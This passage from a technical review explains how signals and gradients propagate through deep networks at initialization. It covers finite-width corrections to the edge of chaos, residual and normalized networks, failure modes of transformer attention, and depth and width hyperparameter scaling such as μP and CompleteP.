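Even the typical value does not describe every pair of inputs in a network. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks initialized on the infinite-width edge, each with 200 layers of 64 neurons. The distance between the two inputs shrank for 93 per cent of the pairs. About two fifths of the variance in the logarithm came from differences between networks, and the rest from differences between pairs in the same network.

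### Gradients take the same walk

The input-output Jacobian multiplies a small difference between two inputs on the forward pass, and its transpose multiplies a gradient on the backward pass. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch randomly oriented vectors by factors with the same distribution. A backpropagated gradient that starts in a random direction therefore follows the same random walk as the distance, with the same a1 and b1. This argument holds at any width, without the gradient independence assumption.

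For tanh networks of width 64 at σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar measured the squared gradient 96 layers below the output. On the infinite-width edge, the median was 0.08 times the value at the output, but the mean was 1.6 times that value, so someone who checked only the average over many networks would conclude that gradients were growing slightly. On the finite-width edge, the median was 0.83 times the value at the output. The gradient of a classification loss on MNIST images, which doesn't start in a perfectly random direction, gave the same results within the measurement error.

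### Where to sit on the edge

After moving the edge of chaos, we still have to choose a point on it. Hayou and colleagues set κ, the rate at which inputs merge, to about 1/L, where L is the depth, to balance nonlinearity against merging. Caesar measured how much of this merging, or compression, a finite network can tolerate.

In the measurement, 128 pairs of inputs with decorrelations from 0.001 to 1 pass through one tanh network, and their decorrelations at the output are compared with those at the input. A smooth curve fitted to the results is the signal, and the scatter around it is the noise. A standard formula converts the signal-to-noise ratio into bits of information per pair. The result is approximate because the formula treats the scatter as Gaussian.

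In 40-layer networks, the information stayed constant up to a signal size between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the width, and then fell. It began to fall when the range of decorrelations had shrunk by a factor of about e between input and output, which corresponds to κL ≈ 2. Caesar's rule is to use the largest signal within this limit. For tanh, this gives q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. For a 100-layer erf network, it gives about 0.12, while the rule of Hayou and colleagues gives 0.08. The limit is empirical, but small training scans also found the best accuracy at or somewhat below it.

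Where the information is constant, its amount depends only on the ratio of width to depth, and is approximately

½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits per pair.

That is 0.57 bits when width equals depth and 1.85 bits when the network is ten times wider than it is deep. Tanh networks transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times as many bits as ReLU networks of the same size at He's setting.

### How much the correction helps training

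Caesar combines these results in an initialization rule called Crinit. The rule sets q* based on the depth and places the network on the finite-width edge at that signal size. It also gives the first layer smaller weights than the standard rules do, so that the signal starts at q* instead of taking several layers to settle there.

The main test used tanh networks of width 64, trained on MNIST for two epochs without normalization layers or residual connections. Each entry below is the mean test accuracy of one hundred networks, using whichever of three learning rates worked best for that rule and depth.

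| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| He, σ_w² = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| LeCun, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Typical signal size preserved, σ_w² = 1.016 | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| Infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Finite-width edge (Crinit) | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement over LeCun's rule comes from the position on the edge and from the first layer, not from the 1/N correction. The networks on the infinite-width edge used the same position rule and kind of first layer as Crinit, and differed only in lacking the correction. At 96 layers, the accuracy of the two kinds of network differed by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. At 32 layers, accuracy was practically identical in a larger comparison with a thousand networks of each kind. The corrected networks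 learned slightly faster, needing about 4 per cent fewer steps to reach 85 per cent training accuracy.

Further tests on Fashion-MNIST isolate the effect of the first layer. After two epochs, 96-layer Crinit networks with Gaussian weights reached 79.8 per cent accuracy, but only 75.4 per cent with a standard first layer. A third version, which kept the standard first-layer weights but shrank the inputs to produce the same signals at initialization as Crinit, reached 77.3 per cent. The small first-layer weights therefore help mainly during training. The size of a gradient step doesn't depend on the size of the weight, so smaller weights change by a larger fraction of their value at each step.

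A search over σ_w² for bias-free tanh networks on Fashion-MNIST gives better evidence for the shift. The best values were 1.41 at 32 layers and 1.19 at 96, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and both above the infinite-width value of 1. When Caesar also gave these networks Crinit's first layer, they matched Crinit's accuracy.

The correction doesn't help very narrow networks. Tanh networks with 96 layers of 32 neurons reached 66.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST with the correction and 68.4 per cent without it. At this ratio of depth to width, being on the finite-width edge and also meeting the compression limit would require a negative bias variance, which is impossible. Leaky ReLU networks avoid this conflict because they don't need a particular signal size. With a slope matched to the depth, they averaged 89.4 per cent, excluding the 22 of 100 networks that diverged.

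Orthogonal weights worked better in these tests. At 96 layers of width 64, even plain orthogonal weights with σ_w² = 1 did better than Gaussian weights with every correction, so reducing the fluctuations helped more than compensating for them.

### Avalanches

On the finite-width edge, the random walk has no drift and can stay above its starting point for many layers before it returns. Ghavasieh and colleagues call such a stretch an avalanche, by analogy with bursts of activity in the brain. They measured avalanches in signal strength in bias-free tanh networks with 3,000 layers. An avalanche's duration D is the number of layers for which the signal stays above its initial strength, and its size S is the excess strength summed across those layers.

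They collected about four million avalanches at each of seven widths. Larger avalanches were rarer, with frequencies proportional to S^(−1.34) and D^(−1.53) when extrapolated to large width. These exponents are close to those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its magnetic regions flip.

*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) explains the exponents by adding finite-width noise to the variance recursion. For tanh at small signal sizes, the noise is proportional to the signal size, so the logarithm of the signal size follows an ordinary random walk, whose excursions have exponents 4/3 and 3/2. Caesar finds the same statistics for the distance between two inputs.

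Ghavasieh also predicts that other activation functions can produce noise proportional to the square root of the signal size. The exponents would then be 3/2 and 2, as in directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads or dies out. Simulations of the recursion gave the predicted exponents in both cases, but the directed-percolation case set φ(z)² to approximately z² + 0.001z near zero. No real-valued activation function can satisfy this, because the expression is negative for z between −0.001 and 0. The claim that a designer can switch between the two kinds of avalanche by choosing the activation function therefore still needs to be tested with a usable function.

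### Recurrent networks depart from the theory sooner

A feedforward network draws new random weights for every layer, so a direction that one layer happens to stretch has no special role in the next. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step and stretches the same directions again and again. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, calculated the effect for linear recurrences, which are components of some current models for long sequences. For a matrix of width n whose entries are complex Gaussians with variance 1/n, the mean square of the state after k steps is

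Q = n/((k+1)(k+2)) × [Π(1 + j/n) − Π(1 − j/n)],

where each product runs over j from 0 to k+1 and the initial mean square is 1. Infinite-width theory predicts that Q stays at 1.

The formula departs from the infinite-width prediction when the number of steps k is of order √n, where n is the width, while a feedforward network departs from it when the depth is of order n. At width 10,000, the mean square is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 9.9 after 300 and about 180 after 400. A feedforward linear network of that width is still close to the infinite-width prediction after 400 layers, because its ratio of depth to width is only 0.04.

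Gradients in the recurrence follow the same formula. With real weights instead of complex ones, the mean square is at least as large, and in Seleznova's experiments it grew even faster in recurrent networks with ReLU. All of these results are for the mean over random matrices. A few exceptional matrices could dominate that mean, so the growth in a typical recurrent network may be slower.

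## Does the principle hold for residual networks and transformers?

Most deep networks in current use contain residual connections, or shortcuts, which add a layer's input to its output. Most also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add attention, which replaces the vector at each position of a sequence with a weighted average over all positions. These components make the exact weight variance less important and the balance between a shortcut and the layer it bypasses more important.

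### What a shortcut does to the signal

A residual layer computes

z^(ℓ+1) = z^(ℓ) + F(z^(ℓ)),

where F is the branch, an ordinary layer with its own random weights. These weights have mean zero and are independent of z^(ℓ), so the cross term averages to zero and the two variances add. Gradients behave similarly. Each step back through a plain layer multiplies the mean-square gradient by χ1, and with a shortcut the factor is 1 + χ1. Signals and gradients therefore can't vanish in such a network, but they can easily explode.

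He initialization makes plain ReLU networks critical, but in a residual network it causes each branch to add as much variance as it receives, so the variance doubles in every block. After 50 blocks it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

One remedy is to make the branches weaker in deeper networks. If each of L branches adds only 1/L of its input's variance, the total growth is (1 + 1/L)^L, which is 2.69 for 50 blocks and never exceeds e. Several popular methods also weaken the branches at initialization. Fixup starts them with small weights, while SkipInit, ReZero and LayerScale multiply each branch by a trainable number that starts at or near zero. Activation shaping, the substitute for shortcuts described earlier, similarly makes each layer nearly linear.

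The other remedy is to normalize the input of each branch. The branch then adds the same variance v in every layer, however large the signal has become:

v = σ_w² E[φ(ζ)²] + σ_b²,

where ζ is a standard Gaussian. The signal size grows linearly, as q_ℓ = q_0 + vℓ. Normalization divides the signal by √q_ℓ, so the branch adds only a/q_ℓ to the gradient factor, with a = σ_w² E[φ′(ζ)²]. In layer ℓ the factor is about 1 + (a/v)/ℓ. Since the sum of 1/ℓ over L layers grows like ln L, the product of these factors grows like L^(a/v), which is a power of depth.

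The table applies each version to the erf network with σ_w² = 1.360 and σ_b² = 0.0466, starting from a signal size of 0.5.

| Version | Signal size after 100 layers | Growth of the mean-square gradient over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 125 | 1,800,000 |
| Shortcut, both branch variances divided by 100 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Shortcut, normalized branch input | 68 | 250 |

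Adding shortcuts to a plain network that is already critical therefore makes its gradients much worse unless the designer also scales or normalizes the branches. Another hundred layers would multiply the gradient by 470 in the second row but by only 2.2 in the last. The signal size in the last network has no fixed upper bound, so it is not strictly of order one, but the network meets Roberts and Yaida's looser definition, which rules out only exponential change.

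### Residual networks without normalization

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out the theory for residual networks without normalization. With tanh, the mean-square gradient grows like e^(A√L), where A is proportional to σ_w. This is faster than any power of depth but slower than an exponential. Large pre-activations saturate tanh, so each branch adds a nearly constant variance and q_ℓ grows like ℓ. Only a fraction of about 1/√ℓ of the neurons remain on the sloping part of tanh, so layer ℓ multiplies the mean-square gradient by a factor that exceeds 1 by order 1/√ℓ. Over L layers these excesses sum to order √L, which gives the exponent.

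Correlations also change slowly, because after ℓ layers a new branch supplies only about 1/ℓ of the signal. Yang and Schoenholz describe such residual networks as hovering over the edge of chaos. In a tanh residual network without biases, the correlation between two inputs falls like ℓ^(−0.36), so making a deep network a hundred times deeper reduces it by a factor of about 5.

They trained many of these networks on MNIST and found that deeper tanh networks needed smaller initial weights. The largest σ_w² that still gave the best test accuracy was about 170/L in one version of the architecture and 145/L in another. A rule that ignores depth, such as Glorot and Bengio's or He's, therefore can't be best at every depth. The networks also trained well despite large gradient growth. At σ_w² = 170/L, the leading term of the formula gives an increase in the mean squared gradient by a factor of about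 a million.

The ReLU results are harder to reconcile with the principle. Signals and backpropagated errors both grow exponentially in these networks, yet accuracy was highest at the largest variances and depths that did not cause numerical overflow, so minimizing gradient growth would have been the wrong choice. Part of the explanation is that the forward signal is largest near the output and the backward signal is largest near the input, so their product, the gradient of a weight, is about the same size in every layer. Yang and Schoenholz found that accuracy instead tracked how far apart the network moves two inputs. Their networks were fully connected and trained on an easy task, so the finding may not extend to modern architectures, but it does show that exponential growth is not always harmful when the forward and backward signals compensate for each other.

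### Batch normalization makes gradients explode

Normalization doesn't always stabilize gradients. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples, makes gradients explode in deep networks without shortcuts. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), by a team that included Yang and Schoenholz, shows that changing the weight variance or activation function can't remove the explosion.

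The rate follows from a formula in *AutoInit* (Tianyu He, Doshi and Gromov, 2022), which the paper states as a conjecture and supports with simulations. For wide layers and large batches, each layer multiplies the mean-square gradient by

E[φ′(ζ)²] / (E[φ(ζ)²] − E[φ(ζ)]²).

The weight variance cancels from the ratio. For ReLU, the numerator is 1/2 and the denominator is 1/2 − 1/(2π), so the factor is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47. Over 50 layers, this compounds to a factor of about 2 × 10⁸. For erf, the factor per layer is 1.23.

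The denominator is the variance of φ(ζ). By a standard inequality for Gaussian variables, it is never larger than the numerator, and the two are equal only if φ is a straight line. This explains why the 2019 paper could reduce the explosion by making the network nearly linear, but could not eliminate it. In a ReLU network, all activations are positive, so different inputs share a large part of their signal. Batch normalization subtracts the shared part and magnifies the rest, which pushes the inputs apart.

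The 2019 paper also found that a single training step greatly reduces the range of gradient sizes. Shortcuts help even before training, because with them the factor in layer ℓ is 1 plus a term of order 1/ℓ, so gradients again grow as a power of depth.

### Measuring criticality in any architecture

Deriving a recursion for every combination of components is slow and sometimes impossible. Doshi and colleagues therefore introduced a quantity that one can measure directly, the averaged partial Jacobian norm. For layers ℓ0 and ℓ it is

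J(ℓ0, ℓ) = E[(1/N_ℓ) Σ_j Σ_i (∂z_j^(ℓ)/∂z_i^(ℓ0))²],

where the average is over random initializations. For adjacent layers of a wide plain network, it equals χ1. Over many layers it is the product of the factors for the individual layers. A network is critical if J stays finite or changes only as a power of depth.

Computing every derivative would require one backward pass for each neuron in layer ℓ. Doshi and colleagues instead multiply the pre-activations of layer ℓ by independent standard Gaussian numbers, add up the products, and backpropagate from the sum. On average, the squared length of the resulting gradient equals the sum of all the squared derivatives, so a few backward passes give a good estimate. In a network made of identical blocks, they measure J between two adjacent blocks near the output, where the signal has had time to settle.

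### Layer normalization with shortcuts

Doshi and colleagues used this quantity to study shortcuts of strength μ, which multiply the input by μ before adding it to the branch. With layer normalization on the pre-activations that enter the branch, the signal size settles at v/(1 − μ²) if μ is less than 1. The gradient factor is then

μ² + (1 − μ²) a/v.

The erf network in the table has a/v = 1.14. Its gradients grow by a factor of e every 7.6 layers at μ = 0, every 9.9 layers at μ = 0.5 and every 38 layers at μ = 0.9. At μ = 1 the second term disappears and the growth factor per layer approaches 1 for any variances and activation function. Doshi and colleagues conclude that a network with μ = 1 is critical at any initialization.

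The variances still determine the exponent a/v in the power law, but only within narrow limits. The exponent is at most 1 for ReLU and 1.23 for erf, however large the weights are.

The normalization also has to come before the addition. If it comes after, it shrinks the shortcut along with the branch, and the signal returns to size 1 in every layer. Each branch then makes up the same share of the signal at every depth, and the gradient factor is constant at (1 + a)/(1 + v). This factor is only about 1.06 for the erf network, but the gradient still grows exponentially with depth.

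On Fashion-MNIST, 50-layer networks with normalized branches and μ = 1 trained at every combination of variances tested. Doshi and colleagues also trained 100-block MLP-Mixers, which are image-recognition networks built from fully connected layers. These networks trained well from a variety of initializations with μ = 1, but only near the critical line with μ = 0.5. A 110-layer residual network for images also trained better as μ increased towards 1.

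### AutoInit

The same measurement can also be used to choose the variances. AutoInit gives every weight matrix and bias vector an extra multiplier, initially 1, and keeps the random weights themselves fixed. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers to minimize

½ Σ (ln J(ℓ, ℓ+1))²,

which is zero when every layer preserves the average squared gradient. At the end, the algorithm absorbs the multipliers into the initial variances. It needs a batch of inputs but no labels. Because it works on the actual network, it also accounts for finite width.

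The sum treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately. Minimizing the logarithm of J for the whole network would suffer from the exploding and vanishing gradients that the method is meant to prevent. Tianyu He and colleagues also considered minimizing (J − 1)² in each layer, but this converges poorly when J is much larger than 1.

AutoInit was tested on ResMLP, an image-recognition architecture with shortcuts but no layer or batch normalization. ResMLP's designers start each branch with a small multiplier. AutoInit instead made all the parameters of a branch somewhat smaller, and reached nearly the same values of J from a starting point far from criticality. On ImageNet photographs, the network reached 74.0 per cent accuracy, compared with the 76.6 per cent its designers reported. The training set-ups differed, so the gap may not come from the initialization. The result suggests that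 AutoInit can replace manual tuning, but not that it improves on a good manual choice.

### Two ways for attention to fail

A transformer represents each word or word fragment, called a token, by a vector. Its layers alternate between attention and a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. In an attention layer, random matrices turn each token's vector x_t into a query, a key and a value. The score of token s for token t is the dot product of t's query and s's key, divided by the square root of the vector's dimension. A softmax exponentiates t's scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for token t is the weighted average of all the values.

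In a transformer, the relevant correlation is between two tokens in the same sequence. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates how this correlation changes for very long sequences. The paper writes the variance of the attention scores as β² ln T, where T is the number of tokens and β measures the size of the query and key weights. For normalized tokens that start out uncorrelated, the behaviour changes abruptly at β = √2.

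This threshold follows from a short calculation. Scores near β² ln T contribute most to the sum of exponentials, because there the rarity of high scores balances their exponential weight. The highest of T Gaussian scores is about √2 β ln T. If β is below √2, a long sequence contains many tokens with scores near β² ln T, and they share the weight. If β is above √2, the sequence has no such scores, and the few highest ones dominate. Giorlandino and Goldt obtained the full result from the random energy model, which describes disordered materials and has the same mathematical form.

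Below the threshold, attention can cause rank collapse. It spreads its weight over so many tokens that every token receives nearly the same average, and their vectors become identical. Above the threshold, it can cause entropy collapse, in which each token puts most of its weight on a few others, determined by the random weights. At β = 1.8, the effective number of tokens each one attends to is only about 5, however long the sequence.

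Shortcuts can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend a small β. Standard settings already keep β well below the level needed. In Giorlandino and Goldt's experiments, the defaults of the widely used Hugging Face library gave β ≈ 0.02.

A drawback of a small β is that the gradients of the query and key weights vanish at initialization for very long sequences. Giorlandino and Goldt argue that this doesn't stop training, because other parameters still receive gradients through the shortcuts, and the first update changes the regular arrangement of token vectors that the calculation depends on.

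### How strong the shortcut must be

Below the threshold, the effect of attention has a simple form. Let q be the mean square of a token's vector, p the covariance of two tokens and σ_v² the variance parameter of the value weights. Attention adds the same vector to every token, so with a shortcut of strength μ one layer gives

p_next = (μ² + σ_v²) p and (q − p)_next = μ² (q − p).

The ratio of what the tokens share to what distinguishes them, p/(q − p), therefore grows by a factor of 1 + σ_v²/μ² per attention layer. Normalization doesn't change this ratio. With σ_v² = 0.2, 60 attention layers multiply it by:

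| Shortcut strength μ | Growth of p/(q − p) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56,000 |
| 1.5 | 166 |
| 2 | 19 |

Tokens always have a little in common, partly because the ReLU layers between the attention layers add correlation, so a factor of 56,000 is enough to make them almost identical. To keep the total growth fixed as the network gets deeper, μ must increase roughly in proportion to √L. This is equivalent to the earlier 1/L rule, because strengthening the shortcut and then normalizing has the same effect as weakening the branch.

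Giorlandino and Goldt calculate the minimum strength more exactly by tracking q and p through every component of the block. They tested the prediction on BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words and normalizes after each addition. A 60-layer model with σ_v² = 0.2 failed to train on a collection of short stories at strength μ = 1, but trained at 1.5 and 2. With β = 1.8, even 12-layer models failed at all three strengths. These experiments used one learning rate and a single pass through the data, so some of the failing models might train under other conditions.

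Normalizing before the branch delays rank collapse considerably. Subtracting the average value vector from the output of attention also helps, because it removes the part that all tokens would otherwise receive. In preliminary tests, 30-layer models with this change trained at settings where models with ordinary attention failed to train. The theory applies less directly to language models that predict the next token, because each token receives information only from earlier ones. Early tokens average over too few others for the calculation to hold, so the predicted collapse affects only later parts of a long sequence.

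### Replacing layer normalization

Some recent transformers replace layer normalization with a function such as tanh(αz) (Dynamic Tanh) or erf(αz) (Derf), where α is trainable. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculates the averaged partial Jacobian norm for these models and for ordinary transformers that normalize before each branch.

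With layer normalization, the mean-square gradient grows like a power of the number of blocks B. The exponent is

s/(s + t),

where s is the variance that the fully connected part of a block adds to the signal, and t is the variance that attention adds once the tokens have become similar. Attention reduces the exponent because it enlarges the signal while adding almost nothing to the gradient. For a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the standard weights make s twice as large as t, so the exponent is 2/3.

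Without normalization, gradients grow like e^(k√B), as in the tanh networks of Yang and Schoenholz. The constant k has no upper limit and increases with the weights. For Derf it is also proportional to α. With the standard weights and α = 1, k is about 0.5, and the leading terms of the two formulas compare as follows:

| Blocks | Layer normalization | Derf, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 128 | 25 | 280 |
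| 1,000 | 100 | 7 million |

The difference is negligible in a 12-block model but large in a very deep one. Alekseev tested the full recursions, which are more accurate than these leading terms, on 128-block vision transformers using real images. The predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values in the middle and deep blocks. They were less accurate in the early blocks, where the correlations between image patches are less uniform than the theory assumes.

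Training was also more fragile without normalization. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Derf models learned more slowly as depth increased and eventually stopped learning. Models with layer normalization learned at about the same speed at every depth tested and tolerated weights up to four times the standard size, while Derf models with a large α failed at smaller weights. A lower learning rate or a longer warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, helped the Derf models.

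Reducing α made Derf models more stable, but a very small α, such as 0.1, slowed learning. Gradient growth doesn't fully determine training speed. At a depth of 12 blocks, Derf with α ≈ 0.9 had about the same gradient growth in the deeper blocks as layer normalization, yet Derf learned more slowly than layer normalization even with α = 0.8. Each setting had only one run, usually of 10 to 20 epochs, so the experiments show where training becomes unstable but not which design ends up more accurate.

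### How much tuning remains

Designers have little reason to search for a critical weight variance in a transformer with a few dozen blocks, full-strength shortcuts and layer normalization before each branch. The architecture already prevents exponential growth and decay, and standard query and key weights are far below the threshold for entropy collapse. The principle of criticality still applies, but designers satisfy it mainly by choosing where to put the shortcuts and normalization.

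Tuning matters again when one of these components is missing or moved. A Derf model needs a suitable α, a deep model that normalizes after the addition needs stronger shortcuts, and a residual network without normalization needs weaker branches as it gets deeper.

Great depth is still a problem even with the standard arrangement. In Alekseev's theory, tokens still merge under layer normalization. With standard vision-transformer weights, their decorrelation falls as B^(−1/3), where B is the number of blocks, so it drops tenfold over a thousand blocks. In the corresponding model with Derf in place of layer normalization, the correlation between tokens levels off at about 0.66. Removing normalization therefore keeps the tokens distinct at any depth, but makes gradients grow faster.

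## What does initialization leave undecided once training begins?

The principle of criticality controls the first forward and backward passes. Gradient descent then changes the weights, and the principle does not specify how large that change should be or how far it should move the hidden signals. Two networks with identical critical variances in their hidden layers can therefore learn very differently. One keeps nearly the same hidden signals throughout training and learns only how to combine them, while the other changes them to suit the task.

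### The free exponent in the output layer

Yaida derives this freedom from the coarser version of the principle, which keeps hidden signals of order one as the width N grows but exempts the output layer. The hidden weights keep their variance of σ_w²/N, while the output layer's weights may have the smaller variance

σ_w²/N^(1+s),

and its biases σ_b²/N^s. The exponent s can't be negative, or the initial output would grow with width.

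In the critical erf network with signal size 0.5 and width 1,000, the output also has a mean square of 0.5 at s = 0, so a typical output is about 0.71. At s = 1, the mean square is 0.0005 and a typical output is about 0.022. The hidden signals are the same in both cases.

The exponent also determines the learning rates. Yaida requires every layer to contribute equally to the neural tangent kernel, the table that governs how a small training step changes the outputs. A layer's contribution is its learning rate times its squared gradient. For the output weights, the gradient consists of the last hidden activations, which don't depend on s. The gradients of earlier layers pass back through the output weights, which shrinks their squares by a factor of N^s. To compensate, the hidden layers need a learning rate N^s times larger:

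- output weights: η0/N
- hidden weights: η0 N^s/N

Here η0 is a constant that doesn't depend on width. With these rates, one step changes the output by an amount of order one for every s.

The change inside the network does depend on s. A step changes the weight W_ij by its learning rate times δ_i φ(z_j), where δ_i is the backward signal. Adding up the effect of N incoming weights changes the pre-activation z_i by about N^s δ_i. Since δ_i has passed through the output weights, its size is about N^(−(1+s)/2), and the pre-activation changes by about

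N^(−(1−s)/2).

At s = 1 this is of order one. Above s = 1 it would grow with width, so Yaida's family ends there. For the erf network of width 1,000:

| | s = 0 | s = 1/2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output before training | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| Learning rate of hidden weights ÷ that of output weights | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Change in a hidden pre-activation per step (order of magnitude) | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 |

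These learning rates are for plain gradient descent. Adam divides out the size of each gradient, so its learning rates scale with different powers of the width.

### Neural-tangent and maximal-update scaling

Setting s = 0 gives neural-tangent scaling. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the hidden signals do not change during training and the neural tangent kernel keeps its initial value. The network then learns like a linear model with fixed random features, where a feature is any quantity the hidden layers compute from the input.

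The choice s = 1 is maximal-update scaling (μP). Its hidden layers receive the largest updates that don't grow with width, so even an infinitely wide network learns new features. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it as an extension of a "mean-field" scaling for networks with one hidden layer. The name "mean-field" is confusing because the mean-field theory of signals applies to the hidden layers at both ends of the family.

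Depth can make up for small changes in each layer. Yaida finds that the overall amount of feature learning depends on

γ = L/N^(1−s).

To keep γ constant as the width N grows, the depth L has to grow like N^(1−s). For example, a network that is made four times wider has to become four times deeper at s = 0 and twice as deep at s = 1/2, but can keep the same depth at s = 1.

At s = 0, γ is the depth-to-width ratio, so adding depth to increase feature learning also increases the random differences between initializations. Larger values of s separate the two effects. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01, but at s = 1/2 its γ is 1.

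Yaida's calculation covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. It doesn't predict which s gives the most accurate network, so Yaida leaves that to experiment and doubts that one value is best for every problem.

### Scaling hyperparameters with depth

Maximal-update scaling has a practical use. Because a step has similar effects at every width, engineers can find a good learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Extending this to depth requires a further choice, which Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied in transformers. They multiply each residual branch by a power of the depth:

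z^(ℓ+1) = z^(ℓ) + L^(−α) F(z^(ℓ)).

Before training, the branches are independent, so their variances add up to about L × L^(−2α) = L^(1−2α). Both α = 1/2 and α = 1 satisfy criticality, because this sum stays bounded for any α of at least 1/2. The earlier remedy for residual networks, in which each branch adds 1/L of its input's variance, corresponds to α = 1/2. With α = 1, each branch adds only 1/L², and a 128-layer network starts out close to the identity function.

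In a residual network with L branches, each multiplied by L^(−α), any α of at least 1/2 keeps signals of order one at initialization, but the right learning rate depends on which α is used. The changes that different layers learn tend to point in the same direction, so their sizes add, rather than their variances. If training changes each branch's weights by a relative amount u, the output changes by about L × L^(−α) × u. To keep this change of order one, u and the learning rate must scale as L^(α−1). They must therefore shrink like 1/√L when α = 1/2, but don't depend on depth when α = 1.

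A transformer branch contains several weight matrices in sequence, so the change in one matrix also multiplies the change in another, producing a second-order effect. Its total size is about L × L^(−α) × u², or L^(α−1). At α = 1/2 and 128 layers, this is only about 9 per cent of the first-order effect, and it approaches zero as depth increases. Each layer then responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights, which researchers call lazy learning. Only α = 1 keeps the second-order effect from shrinking with depth. Dey and colleagues call this version CompleteP, for complete feature learning.

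Language models with 2 to 128 layers were each trained on 300 million tokens. With α = 1, the setting used in CompleteP, the best learning rate and the best initial standard deviation of the weights stayed the same at all depths. Both shifted with depth at α = 1/2, under maximal-update scaling without a depth rule, and under standard settings. In larger models, with 1.9 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than maximal-update scaling at the best width-to-depth ratio, and 34.4 per cent less at 179 layers.

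The result contradicts an earlier argument by Greg Yang's group that α = 1/2 works best and that hyperparameters can't truly transfer across depth at any α. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement. In its theory, the older rule is right for branches with a single weight matrix, and the CompleteP rule is right for branches with two or more. Its experiments included a transformer similar to GPT-2, trained with Muon, an optimizer that computes an update for each weight matrix as a whole. The best learning rate shifted with depth under the older rule but not under the CompleteP rule.

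*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to Scion, a related optimizer, and reports learning-rate transfer across depth in language models, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also gives a branch factor of 1/L in its recipe for scaling up a transformer.

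Networks without shortcuts need a much larger learning-rate correction as they get deeper. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that their maximal-update learning rate falls like L^(−3/2), where L is the depth. Making such a network 64 times deeper, for example going from 2 layers to 128, therefore requires a learning rate 512 times smaller. Under CompleteP, the same change in depth does not change the learning rate of the hidden weights.

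### Is criticality enough for good generalization?

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* that starting on the edge of chaos is "necessary but insufficient" for the best generalization in deep networks. A designer must also choose κL, the rate κ at which inputs merge multiplied by the depth L. Hayou and colleagues set this product to about 1.

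The argument concerns the neural tangent kernel on the edge. If κL is very small, the kernel's entry for two different inputs is almost as large as its entry for an input with itself. The network can barely treat the inputs differently, and training is slow. If κL is very large, the entry for any two different inputs is a third of the entry for an input with itself, however similar they are. A training example then affects the predictions for all new inputs equally, and the network can't generalize.

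The erf network with κ = 1/6 shows the second effect. If one pair of inputs has decorrelation 0.01 and another has 0.1, their kernel entries after 100 layers are about 0.86 and 0.48 of the value for identical inputs, in the approximation that Tamai and colleagues use. After 10,000 layers they are about 0.35 and 0.34, so the kernel barely distinguishes the pairs.

The recommended range for κL is too wide to guide a designer. For data whose decorrelations run from 0.01 to 1, it extends from about 0.1 to about 1,000, with an input-dependent constant set to 1. The erf network would fall within that range at any depth up to about 6,000 layers. Tamai and colleagues trained no networks to test the claim about generalization, and their calculation applies to the neural-tangent end of Yaida's family, where features don't change. The word "necessary" should also be qualified by depth, because Pretorius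 and colleagues found that a wide range of variances worked equally well in networks of up to 20 layers.

Trained networks support the claim that some positions on the edge are better than others. In the MNIST experiments of Ghavasieh and colleagues, deep tanh networks learned best near σ_w² = 1 with almost no bias, rather than along the whole edge. They explain this by susceptibility, the rate at which the settled signal strength √q* changes with σ_w². Without bias, q* is about (σ_w² − 1)/2 just above σ_w² = 1, so this rate grows like 1/√(σ_w² − 1) and becomes infinite at the critical point. Biases flatten this peak, and accuracy after ten epochs fell as it flattened. However, κ is also small near this point and grows along the edge, so slower merging there would produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

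### Does training keep a network near criticality?

In *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Han (2025) tracked the standard deviations of the weights in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model trained from scratch with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Most weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02. For the query, key and value weights, the standard deviations rose sharply within the first few thousand steps in the lower layers and more slowly in the higher layers. All of them eventually settled into narrow bands. In the matrix that Han examined more closely, most weights moved towards zero while a few became large.

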